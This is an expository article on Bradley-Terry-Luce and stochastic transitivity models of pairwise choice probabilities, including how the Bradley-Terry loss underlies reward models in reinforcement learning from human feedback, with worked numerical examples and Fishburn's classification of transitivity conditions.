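# Bradley-Terry-Luce and stochastic transitivity models of pairwise human preferences

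## What is being modelled when people choose between two options?

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by showing people two options at a time and asking which they prefer. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a mathematical basis in 1927, and descendants of his approach are now used to rank chess players, measure attitudes and train the language models behind AI chatbots. People do not always give the same answer to the same question, and different people give different answers, so a model of pairwise preference describes the probability that one option is chosen over the other. It also has to specify how the probabilities for different pairs are related.

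The Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model and the stochastic transitivity conditions both describe the probability of choosing one option over another. The BTL model gives every option one score and computes each probability from the difference between two scores. The stochastic transitivity conditions, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn classified in 1973, don't require scores and only forbid certain combinations of probabilities.

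### Forced choice and the majority relation

In the standard experiment, called two-alternative forced choice, the participant must pick one of two options and cannot answer "neither" or "I don't mind". P(a, b) is the probability that the participant picks a over b. Because the participant must pick one, P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1, so a single number describes each pair. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of m options, and the numbers for all the pairs form the table of choice probabilities.

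People's choices vary more when the options are close. *Experience and rationality under risk* retested each subject on one earlier choice at which that subject had been nearly indifferent, and subjects gave the same answer in 70.8 percent of cases. Reversal rates of up to a third are common in that literature. The participants in *Can Brain Waves Really Tell If a Product Will Be Purchased?* saw 66 pairs of products seven times each, and on average they changed their choice more than twice for only about six pairs. Many of the probabilities in the table can therefore be near 0 or 1, with the variation concentrated in pairs that are close. Forced choice adds to the variation, because someone with no preference still has to answer.

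The probabilities in the table define a majority relation, in which a beats b when P(a, b) is greater than one half. This relation ignores the size of the margin, so 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. It is not always a ranking. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the three options form a majority cycle, and none beats both of the others.

A person's choices can form a cycle without her being confused about what she prefers. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober worked through the statistics of this problem in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) and illustrated it a year later in *Transitivity of Preferences*. In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Out of 30 offers for each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee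 shop over the alumni center 20 times. These choices form a majority cycle in which each probability is two thirds. The adviser always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of her three teaching days, Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student combines her choices across days.

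If three voters replace the three weekdays, the example becomes the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the table of probabilities is the same as the adviser's.

### One person many times, or many people once

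That coincidence points to an ambiguity in P(a, b). Regenwetter and colleagues explain that an experimenter can ask one person to make each comparison N times, or ask N people to make each comparison once. Either way, the experimenter counts the wins for a and divides by N. P(a, b) is how often the one person picks a in the repeated-trials reading, and the share of people who prefer a in the population reading, at least if each of them would stick to the same answer.

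Repeated trials count as independent only if the person does not simply remember their last answer, so experimenters put unrelated questions ("decoys") between trials. The person's way of choosing must also stay the same during the session. The population reading requires people who answer independently of one another and come from the population the researcher cares about.

Even for one person, the source of the variation is an open question. In a critical commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, a 2010 brain-imaging paper by Kalenscher and colleagues, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) contrasted two accounts. In the first, the person's preferences change from moment to moment and each answer matches the current preference, as with the adviser. In the second, the person has one fixed preference and sometimes answers wrongly, with an error probability of at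 most one half. The disputed data came from 30 people who each answered 200 questions, 20 repetitions of 10 pairs of lotteries. That is a lot of data by the field's standards, but a majority relation inferred from the counts can still differ from the true one. If a person's true P(a, b) is 0.6, they will choose b more often than a in about one of every eight sets of 20 trials.

The table also doesn't record which answers go together. For five options, a full description of how a population answers all ten comparisons takes 1,023 numbers, by Regenwetter and colleagues' count, because each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers has its own probability and these probabilities sum to one. The table contains only ten numbers, so very different populations can share the same table. A 0.6 probability of choosing a over b could describe a hundred people who each pick a six times in ten, sixty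 people who always pick a and forty who always pick b, or a group in which half pick a nine times in ten and the other half three times in ten.

### Whose probability a language model learns from

Developers of language models use pairwise comparison in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a model already tuned on examples of good answers. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which they draw two different responses from the model to a prompt, such as a user's question, and a human rater picks the better one. Each record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. A separate network, the reward model, is trained on many such records to give each response to a prompt a single number, so that chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. In the last stage,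 the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses receive high rewards, while a penalty keeps it close to where it started (Raheja and Pochhi, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026). The language model being adjusted is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. A reward model's training objective most commonly comes from the Bradley-Terry model, the name that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and most of the machine-learning literature use for BTL on pairs.

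Raters find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two responses is more accurate. The comparisons come from many raters, and most pairs get only one answer from one person, whereas the psychologists' designs put the same question to one person repeatedly or to a large panel.

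The usual way to make sense of such data is the population reading. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat the one label on a pair as a random draw from the whole population's preferences, and they remark that mainstream reward models rely on this assumption, often without anyone stating it. They also stress that a pair of responses typically has no "true label", since raters may legitimately want different things. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adds another layer. There, each query goes to a rater whom the developer picks at random, and that rater's answer is itself random, with more noise when the two responses are close in value to that rater. The probability behind the label is then an average over raters of their individual choice probabilities:

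P(a, b) = (1/n) · [P₁(a, b) + P₂(a, b) + … + Pₙ(a, b)]

where Pᵢ(a, b) is the probability that rater i picks a. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls this the pooled win probability and trains its reward on it. The average mixes disagreement between people with wavering inside each person, and the pooled data alone cannot separate the two.

The BTL formula can be derived from different assumptions about where the randomness in choices comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each response has one true value, that each rater judges it with a personal bias, and that each rater's answer is then fully determined. The only randomness is in which rater answers. They note that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the comparison instead.

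The difference matters in practice to a developer, though. Suppose P(a, b) is 0.6. If the 40 percent of answers for b are slips by people who really favour a, then a policy that always produces a gives everyone what they want. If 40 percent of people want b, the same policy ignores their preference. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, criticise automated judges that learn from one verdict per pair, because a majority label discards the minority view and makes a 50/50 split look like a settled question. Reward modelling often loses the same information even when several raters see a pair, since a 60 percent majority leaves the same label as a 95 percent one. According to *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), the preference-tuning literature tends to assume that raters are alike and to merge their answers by majority vote or a similar rule.

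The reading also determines what counts as an error. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20 percent in many preference datasets. Under the population reading, a dissenting answer is not a mistake, so such a figure is hard to interpret without knowing who disagreed and why. Some answers are plainly noise, though. Liu and colleagues model a tired or careless rater as someone who considers some pairs properly and flips a coin for the rest. If raters consider only half of their comparisons properly, a true probability of 0.8 appears in the data as 0.65. Such coin-flipping pulls every entry in the table towards one half. It leaves the majority relation intact, unless everyone flips coins all the time, but it distorts the margins and therefore harms any model that relies on them.

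A network can learn something about population shares from a single answer per pair, because it can pool information across similar pairs. Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 labels, with either ten labels on each of 5,000 pairs or one label on each of 50,000. They then measured how far an automated judge's predicted probabilities lay from the shares in a held-out set with ten labels per pair. For the language model Gemma-2-9B, the best version trained on single labels had a mean squared error of 0.076, compared with 0.097 for the best version trained on ten labels per pair. The two versions used different training methods, so the difference may not be due to the allocation of labels alone. The raters were also simulated by another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering as randomly drawn personas. Li and colleagues did this because most existing datasets have too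 few human raters per pair to estimate a share at all.

### Why the table needs a model

If people had compared every pair hundreds of times, one could simply count how often they chose each option. Chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of two language models, come close to this. Sun and colleagues cite an arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, which would be about 200 for each of the 8,385 possible pairs if they were spread evenly.

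Reward-model data are very different. The competitors are single responses, and each is typically compared only once, so N responses yield about N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate score for each response, which takes a number of random comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. In addition, the policy generates the responses that matter most during training, and the reward model has to score them even though no rater has seen them.

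Two inferences extend the data to responses and pairs that nobody has compared. The network generalizes from one response to another. It turns each text into a list of numerical features and learns how reward depends on them, so it can score a new response by its resemblance to old ones. The preference model generalizes from one pair to another. It specifies what the probabilities for some pairs imply about the rest. Data can check both inferences where comparisons exist. Beyond that range, the inference is underdetermined, as *From Approximation to Emergence* says of reward models.

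Suppose raters have compared response A with response B many times, and B with C many times, but never A with C, all for the same prompt. The choice probabilities for the first two pairs are known, but any prediction about A and C has to come from the preference model.

| Probability that the row option wins | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | ? |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.8 |
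| C | ? | 0.2 | – |

Even if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the definition of a choice probability allows P(A, C) to be 0.3. Raters might pick A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer, and C over A because it is half the length, which would create a majority cycle. Most people would guess that A beats C, and many would expect it to do so comfortably, but ruling out the cycle requires an assumption about how people choose.

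The BTL model uses the two known probabilities, A over B and B over C, to calculate an exact value for the third, A over C, through the logistic function of a score difference. A stochastic transitivity condition gives only a lower limit, which depends on the condition adopted. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that the weakest of the usual conditions amounts to requiring that the majority relation be transitive. A standard reward model also gives an exact value, because it assigns a score to each of A, B and C. The policy then trains on those scores even if no rater compares A with C.

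## What does the Bradley-Terry-Luce model assume?

The BTL model gives every option a positive weight v and makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to its weight:

P(a, b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b))

An option of weight 6 therefore beats an option of weight 1 in six choices out of seven. Machine-learning papers usually write the model with scores, where an option's score r is the natural logarithm of its weight. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by v(a) gives the logistic form:

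P(a, b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve. It equals one half when the two scores are equal, and it approaches 0 and 1 at its ends without reaching either.

A third form is the easiest for working by hand. The odds of a over b are P(a, b) divided by P(b, a), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Under BTL the odds equal v(a)/v(b), and their logarithm equals the score difference:

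ln [P(a, b) / P(b, a)] = r(a) − r(b)

Odds therefore multiply along a chain of comparisons, and log-odds add. In the earlier example with three responses, raters pick A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.8. The odds are 1.5 and 4, so the odds of A over C are 1.5 × 4 = 6, and P(A, C) is 6/7, or about 0.857. Weights of 6, 4 and 1 for A, B and C reproduce all three probabilities. A's score is 0.405 higher than B's, and B's is 1.386 higher than C's, so A's is 1.792 higher than C's.

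The model's probabilities depend only on score differences, so m options need m − 1 parameters. For five options, four parameters determine all ten pairwise probabilities.

### Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Luce

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rate players in chess tournaments. He looked for the weights that make the observed results most probable. With these weights, each player's expected number of wins equals their actual number of wins. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the same formula in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice in general. The Elo ratings of chess players are BTL scores on a different scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale, response A would be about 70 points above B and 311 above C.

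Luce's choice axiom concerns menus, which are sets of any size from which a person picks one option. If M′ is part of a larger menu M, and a belongs to M′, the axiom requires that

P(a from M) = P(a from M′) × P(something in M′ from M)

In other words, the person might as well narrow the menu down to M′ first and then choose from M′ as if nothing else had been on offer. The BTL formula follows in two lines. Let M′ contain only a and b:

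P(a from M) = P(a, b) × [P(a from M) + P(b from M)]

P(a, b) = P(a from M) / [P(a from M) + P(b from M)]

This is the ratio form, where each option's weight is its share of choices from the full menu. Luce also proved that the weights are unique except for a common factor.

The axiom implies that the odds of choosing a over b stay the same whatever other options are available, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of Bradley-Terry reward models, since a response gets the same reward regardless of its competitors. Duplicate options show why the requirement is strong. Suppose someone picks coffee over tea half the time and is then offered a second, identical cup of coffee as well. The odds of each coffee against the tea must stay even, so each of the three drinks is chosen a third of the time and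 coffee's total share rises to two thirds, though most people would expect it to stay at about half.

Raters of language models normally see only pairs, though, and Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that the axiom is vacuous for pairs. A pair has no smaller subset that still offers a choice, so pairwise data cannot test the axiom itself, although they can test the formula it implies.

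### Random utilities and the shape of the noise

A different derivation starts from Thurstone's 1927 theory, in which each option produces an impression in a person that varies from moment to moment. The impression equals a fixed value u plus random noise X, and the person picks the option with the larger impression. P(a, b) is therefore the probability that u(a) + X(a) exceeds u(b) + X(b). In Case V of the theory, the noise is normally distributed with the same spread for every option. Thurstone chose the normal distribution tentatively and suggested that others might be tried.

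The Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long right tail, leads to BTL. The probability that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives the proof, which he credits to Holman and Marley. If Y is an exponential waiting time with mean 1, then −ln Y has the Gumbel distribution. If each option's value is u = ln v, the impression of a is ln v(a) − ln Y(a) = ln(v(a)/Y(a)), so the person picks a when Y(a)/v(a) is the smaller of the two ratios.

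Each ratio behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings, when the clock for a has rate v(a) and the clock for b has rate v(b). Option a wins if its clock rings first. To find the probability, multiply the density for a's clock ringing at time t by the probability that b's clock is still silent, and add up over all times:

P(a, b) = ∫₀^∞ v(a) e^(−v(a)t) · e^(−v(b)t) dt = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b))

Pairwise data cannot establish that the noise is Gumbel. Noise affects a choice between two options only through the difference between their noise terms, and Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that independent noise leads to BTL on pairs exactly when this difference follows the logistic distribution. Yellott showed that some other noise distributions also have logistic differences. The Gumbel distribution is the only possibility if BTL must also hold for choices among three options.

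Yellott also offers a reason to favour Gumbel noise. If one menu has one cup each of coffee, tea and milk, and another has ten of each, it seems reasonable that coffee's total share of choices should be the same on both. Among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. The largest of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw shifted up by ln 10, so going from one cup to ten raises the best cup of every drink by the same amount. The requirement is weaker than Luce's axiom because it only covers menus that duplicate every drink equally.

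*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents reward modelling in these terms, where the noise distribution determines the link function and so the training objective. In practice, the choice of link hardly affects predictions for options that are fairly close. With Thurstone's normal link, the probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 correspond to differences of 0.253 and 0.842 in units of noise. These add up to 1.095, which gives a P(A, C) of about 0.863, compared with 0.857 under BTL. An experimenter would need around 13,000 comparisons of A with C to make that gap twice the standard error, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly.

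Dawkins proposed a third model in 1969, in which each option has a threshold for triggering a choice. For pairs, its predictions are the same as those of a Thurstone model whose noise differences follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp central peak. Its prediction for A and C is 0.84. According to Yellott, all three models fitted Dawkins's pairwise data very well.

The predictions separate when options are far apart. Suppose a beats b with probability 0.99 and b beats c with probability 0.99:

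| Model | P(A, C) from 0.6 and 0.8 | Chance that c beats a, from 0.99 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Dawkins (Laplace link) | 0.840 | 1 in 5,000 |
| BTL (logistic link) | 0.857 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Thurstone Case V (normal link) | 0.863 | about 1 in 600,000 |

### The product rule

The BTL model can be checked without estimating any scores. For any three options it requires that

P(a, b) · P(b, c) · P(c, a) = P(a, c) · P(c, b) · P(b, a)

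This follows from writing each probability as its ratio of weights. The numerators on the left are v(a), v(b) and v(c), and the same three appear on the right in a different order. The denominators on both sides are v(a) + v(b), v(b) + v(c) and v(a) + v(c), so the two products are equal.

The left side is the probability that three independent answers form the cycle a over b, b over c and c over a. The right side is the probability of the reverse cycle. BTL allows individual answers to form cycles, but both directions must be equally likely. For responses A, B and C, each direction has probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 1/7, or about 0.069, so about one in seven sets of three independent answers would be cyclic, even though the majority preferences form a consistent ranking. The adviser with the three meeting places violates the rule badly, because her probabilities are all two thirds in one direction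 and one third in the other, which gives products of 8/27 and 1/27.

The product rule also implies the BTL formula, provided that every probability is positive. Pick any option z as a reference, set v(z) = 1, and let the weight of every other option x be its odds against z, P(x, z)/P(z, x). Applying the rule to a, b and z and rearranging gives

P(a, b) / P(b, a) = [P(a, z) / P(z, a)] · [P(z, b) / P(b, z)] = v(a) / v(b)

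The rearrangement divides by P(b, a), P(b, z) and P(z, a), so none of them may be zero. Zeros also let a table satisfy the rule without fitting the model. If a always beats both b and c, then P(b, a) and P(c, a) are zero, so both products are zero and the rule holds whatever happens between b and c. But no finite weights produce a probability of exactly 1.

Real data often omit some pairs and contain zeros. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm therefore extend the rule to cycles of any length and apply it only to the comparisons that exist and the choices that people sometimes make. Data fit the Luce model if and only if the two products are equal for every such cycle. Some experiments can never contradict the model because their designs contain no cycles. Experimenters often use a "star" design, for example, which compares every option only with one fixed reference option. Comparing A with B and B with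 C, but not A with C, also produces no cycle. In most reward-model datasets, each response is compared with only one other, so the choice frequencies alone can't test BTL.

### Seven assumptions that can fail

When data contradict the model, it helps to know which assumption is at fault. The seven assumptions below are not all logically independent, but each is the problem in some cases.

No choice is certain under BTL, so there is always a small probability that a rater will pick gibberish over a correct answer. If raters prefer one response every time, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score fits best. Some economists allow options to have zero probability by using two-stage models, which Alós-Ferrer and Mihm review. In these models, a person first discards some options, such as those below a threshold, and then chooses among the rest according to the Luce formula.

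BTL also makes the majority relation transitive, because a majority prefers a to b exactly when r(a) is greater than r(b). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* objects that people's preferences are not transitive. The majority preferences of Condorcet's three voters form a cycle, which would contradict the model even though each voter's own preferences are transitive.

BTL requires more than a transitive majority relation, because log-odds must also add along a chain. If P(A, C) were 0.7 in the running example, the ranking would still be A, B, C, but the log-odds of A over C would be 0.85, less than half of the 1.79 that BTL requires. Any cycle violates additivity, but additivity can also fail without a cycle, as it does here.

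The Bradley-Terry-Luce model also assumes a logistic link. Thurstone's Case V gives every option a score, and its score differences add up, but it violates the product rule slightly because its link is normal. Both models belong to the wider family of Fechner models, which allow any increasing link.

The noise must also be the same for every pair, however alike the two options are. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, describe a class of models that keep one score per option but divide the score difference by a distance between the two options:

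P(a, b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b))

F is the link function, and d is small when the options are similar. The nested logit model, one member of the class, keeps the logistic link and sorts the options into groups, with a distance of 1 between groups and at most 1 within a group. Suppose two responses from different groups have a score difference that gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 0.6. If they were instead two drafts of the same text, with a distance of 0.5, the difference would count double, raising the odds to 1.5² = 2.25 and the probability to 0.69. A BTL model fitted to such choices would have to misstate some of the margins, because the same score difference can give a probability of 0.6 for one pair and 0.69 for another.

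BTL assumes that one scale fits all raters. Andrich, in *Comparisons vs. Preferences*, objects that Luce's axiom contains no term for the person, although preferences obviously depend on who is choosing. Even if every rater follows BTL exactly, averages across raters can depart from it substantially. For example, suppose P(A, B) is 0.9 and P(B, C) is 0.95 in one group of raters, and they are 0.3 and 0.65 in another group of equal size. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8, as in the running example, and from these BTL predicts that P(A, C) is 0.857. But BTL gives 0.994 in the first group and 0.443 in the second, which average to 0.72. If the groups swapped their values of P(B, C), the averages for the two known pairs would stay the same, but the average for A and C would be 0.92. The correct prediction therefore depends on which opinions about the two known pairs are held by the same people.

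Finally, the judgements must be independent, whether they come from one person or many. This assumption can fail even when the formula is correct for every pair. Suppose a rater ranks A, B and C, and the developer splits the ranking into three pairs. The three answers can never form a cycle, but independent answers with the same probabilities would about one time in seven. The developer might still recover the right scores but would be too confident in them, because one judgement would be counted as three.

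*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists the lack of ties as a limitation of Bradley-Terry, which, like forced choice, does not allow the answer "about the same".

### From choice probabilities to a reward model

A reward model replaces the list of scores with a neural network. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next word, and add a layer that turns the final internal state into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The added part can be small. *OR Else* (2026) built its reward model by freezing a language model of about a billion parameters and training only a new section of about one million on 8,000 pairs of responses.

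Suppose a rater chose response y⁺ over response y⁻. BTL gives that answer the probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). If the judgements are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The developer wants the scores that make this product as large as possible, as Zermelo did for chess players. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which training then makes as small as possible:

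Loss = −Σ ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

A pair with equal scores contributes ln 2, or about 0.693, to the loss. The contribution falls to 0.049 if the chosen response leads by 3 points and rises to 3.049 if it trails by 3 points. The gradient with respect to the score gap is equal in magnitude to the probability that the network assigns to the rejected response, so a pair whose chosen response already has probability 0.95 produces a tenth of the gradient of a pair with equal scores.

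When many raters judge the same pair, A and B, the share who prefer A determines the score difference that minimizes the loss for that pair. If 60 out of 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest when σ of the score difference equals 0.6, which means a difference of 0.405. With a single label, the loss for that pair keeps falling however large the difference becomes, so the difference keeps growing unless fitting other pairs or some limit on training stops it.

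This loss remains the usual choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) presents Bradley-Terry as the framework for the standard reward model, and *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for pairwise data in RLHF. Developers have alternatives when each response can be marked right or wrong, which isn't the case for essays or advice. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026), for example, compares the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared-error loss that trains the network to predict whether a model-written computer program passes its tests.

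The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change it. More generally, r(x, y) + c(x) fits the data exactly as well as r(x, y) for any function c. A reward of 3 for a recipe and 1 for an explanation of tax law is therefore no evidence that raters think better of the recipe. The overall level of the rewards the network outputs for each prompt depends on how training began and how the network generalizes. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports reward differences separately for each configuration, and it uses one shared reward model to compare different language models.

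A gap in scores has a fixed meaning under BTL: a lead of one point always corresponds to odds of e, or about 2.72 to 1. But comparisons can determine the gap between two responses only if they connect them. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that if the comparisons fall into unconnected groups, the weights in each group can be rescaled independently. Different prompts form such groups, and so do separate pairs under one prompt. If raters compare only A with B and C with D, the BTL formula places no constraint on the gap between A and C. In a typical reward-model dataset, that gap comes from how the network generalizes, and the logistic function only converts it into a probability.

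## What weaker conditions did Fishburn classify?

In the running example, raters choose A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.8, so the BTL model fixes P(A, C) at 0.857. By the early 1970s, psychologists and economists had proposed several weaker conditions that allow a range of values for P(A, C). Peter Fishburn's *Binary choice probabilities: on the varieties of stochastic transitivity* (1973) collected these conditions and proved which ones imply which others. Ryan's *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I* (2016) redrew Fishburn's diagram of the implications and added another type of model to it.

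Condition X implies condition Y if every table of choice probabilities that satisfies X also satisfies Y. One table that satisfies Y but not X is enough to show that Y doesn't imply X.

### Four kinds of stochastic transitivity

The four best-known conditions all apply when people choose a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time. Each sets a different lower limit on P(a, c).

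| Condition | Lower limit on P(a, c) | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) | one half | at least 0.5 |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) | the smaller of P(a, b) and P(b, c) | at least 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | the larger of P(a, b) and P(b, c) | at least 0.8 |
| Strict stochastic transitivity | as SST, but P(a, c) must exceed both if both are above one half | more than 0.8 |

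Each condition implies the ones above it in the table. None of them sets an upper limit on P(A, C) here, so a value of 0.99 would satisfy all four.

The conditions apply to the options in every order, so they sometimes exclude slightly more than the table shows. In this example, WST requires P(A, C) to be above 0.5. If it were exactly 0.5, C would be even with A, and because A beats B, WST would require C to be at least even with B. But C beats B only 20 percent of the time.

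WST holds exactly when the majority relation is transitive, with ties included. In a 1969 paper on intransitive preferences, Tversky called it the most general probabilistic version of transitivity and argued that inconsistency alone cannot explain a violation. Someone with one fixed ranking who errs on fewer than half of the trials for each pair still produces a majority relation that matches the ranking. The adviser with the three meeting places violates WST, but her ranking changes from day to day.

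SST can be too strict even for a sensible person. He and Natenzon retell an example that Luce and Suppes credited to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, and would pick each half the time. The child is then shown a second bicycle, identical to the first except for small improvements such as a bell, and always picks it over the first. SST then requires the child to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time, even though a bell might not be enough to settle that choice. MST only requires the child to choose it at least half the time.

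He and Natenzon use a slightly stricter version of MST, in which P(a, c) must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. In the running example, this excludes a value of exactly 0.6. Finite data cannot separate the two versions, because no experiment can distinguish 0.6 from a number just above it. The stricter version matters only because it matches a particular model exactly.

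The word "strong" causes more confusion. Most authors use it for SST, but Tversky and Russo's 1969 paper on binary choice used "strong stochastic transitivity" for the condition that Fishburn called strict, and He and Natenzon do the same. If P(A, C) were exactly 0.8, the data would satisfy strong transitivity under one usage and violate it under the other. Model names are also confusing, since the lecture slides *Representations with Thresholds & Representation of Choice Probabilities* use "strict-utility model" for BTL and "strong-utility model" for what this section calls a Fechner model.

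### Comparing two options through a third

Another way to compare a with b is to see how well each does against some other option. Four more conditions take this approach. Each must hold for all options, and P(a, a) counts as one half by convention:

- *Weak substitutability*: if P(a, b) ≥ 1/2, then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c).
- *Substitutability*: P(a, b) ≥ 1/2 if and only if P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c).
- *Independence*: P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c) if and only if P(a, d) ≥ P(b, d).
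- *Weak independence*: if P(a, c) > P(b, c), then P(a, d) ≥ P(b, d).

Weak substitutability turns out to be SST in another form. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, gave the proof. Suppose that SST holds and that P(a, b) is at least one half. Three cases are possible:

1. P(b, c) is at least one half. SST applied to a, b and c gives P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c) directly.
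2. P(b, c) is below one half and P(a, c) is not. Then P(a, c) is obviously the larger.
3. P(b, c) and P(a, c) are both below one half. Then c beats a, and a is at least even with b, so SST applied to c, a and b gives P(c, b) ≥ P(c, a). Subtracting both sides from 1 gives P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c).

To prove the converse, suppose that weak substitutability holds and that P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least one half. Since P(a, b) ≥ 1/2, weak substitutability implies that P(a, c) ≥ P(b, c). Since P(b, c) ≥ 1/2, it also implies that P(b, a) ≥ P(c, a), which is the same as P(a, c) ≥ P(a, b). P(a, c) is therefore at least as large as both P(a, b) and P(b, c), as SST requires.

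Because of this equivalence, SST lets someone who can't compare every pair infer the order of the missing ones. Suppose raters compared A with B and A with C, but not B with C, and chose A with probability 0.6 over B and 0.8 over C. Under SST, B must beat C, because C does worse against A, and P(B, C) can be at most 0.8. The BTL model would put it at 0.727. Under MST, P(B, C) could be as low as 0.4, and WST would allow any value. A star design, which compares every other option only with one common option, can therefore rank options with different win rates under SST but not under MST.

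Substitutability and independence are equivalent. Setting c equal to b in the definition of independence makes P(b, c) equal to 1/2, which gives substitutability. Conversely, if substitutability holds, both comparisons in the definition of independence are equivalent to P(a, b) ≥ 1/2, so they agree. Tversky and Russo proved that both conditions are also equivalent to strict stochastic transitivity.

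Ryan adapts an example from Luce and Suppes to show that SST alone does not imply substitutability. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 2/3. SST holds because P(A, C) equals the larger of the other two probabilities. But B and C do equally well against A, so substitutability would require P(B, C) to be 1/2 rather than 2/3.

### Weak independence and ties

Fishburn introduced weak independence, which prevents a from doing better than b against one opponent and worse against another. In the running example, it requires P(A, C) to be at least 0.8, just as SST does. Because A beats B, A does better than B against B itself (0.6 compared with 0.5). A must then do at least as well as B against C, which gives P(A, C) ≥ P(B, C) = 0.8. Weak independence and SST can differ only if two different options are exactly even.

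When ties occur, weak independence can hold without WST. The lecture slides describe cups of coffee that differ by single granules of sugar, where a drinker can taste large differences but not the difference between neighbouring cups. Suppose she likes sugar and compares a sweet, a medium and a plain cup. She chooses sweet over medium and medium over plain with probability 0.5 each, but sweet over plain with probability 0.7. WST fails because plain ties with medium and medium ties with sweet, but she chooses plain over sweet with probability only 0.3. Weak independence holds because a sweeter cup never does worse than a less sweet one against any opponent.

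WST can also hold without weak independence. In the running example with P(A, C) = 0.7, the majority relation ranks A above B above C. But A does better than B against B and worse than B against C, which violates weak independence. The two conditions are therefore logically independent, as Fishburn found.

Even together, they do not guarantee SST, a result Ryan believes to be new. In his example, A beats B with probability 3/4, B and C are even, and A beats C with probability 2/3. The majority relation is transitive, and for any two options, one does at least as well as the other against every opponent. But SST would require P(A, C) to be at least 3/4.

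The slides list one more condition, interval stochastic transitivity, which involves four options:

max[P(a, d), P(b, c)] ≥ min[P(a, c), P(b, d)]

Under interval stochastic transitivity, if a beats c and b beats d, each with probability at least 0.8, then a must beat d or b must beat c with probability at least 0.8. Weak independence implies this condition, because one of a and b must do at least as well as the other against both c and d. If c and b are the same option, interval stochastic transitivity reduces to the inequality that MST requires whenever P(a, b) and P(b, d) are both above one half. Apart from ties, it is therefore between weak independence and MST in strength.

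### Scores without score differences

The conditions so far describe only probabilities. Each of the main ones also matches a type of model with scores, and the weakest of these score models come from the idea of scalability. A table of probabilities is scalable if every option a has a score u(a) and

P(a, b) = F(u(a), u(b))

for some function F of the two scores. F needn't depend on their difference. The versions of scalability differ in how sensitive F must be.

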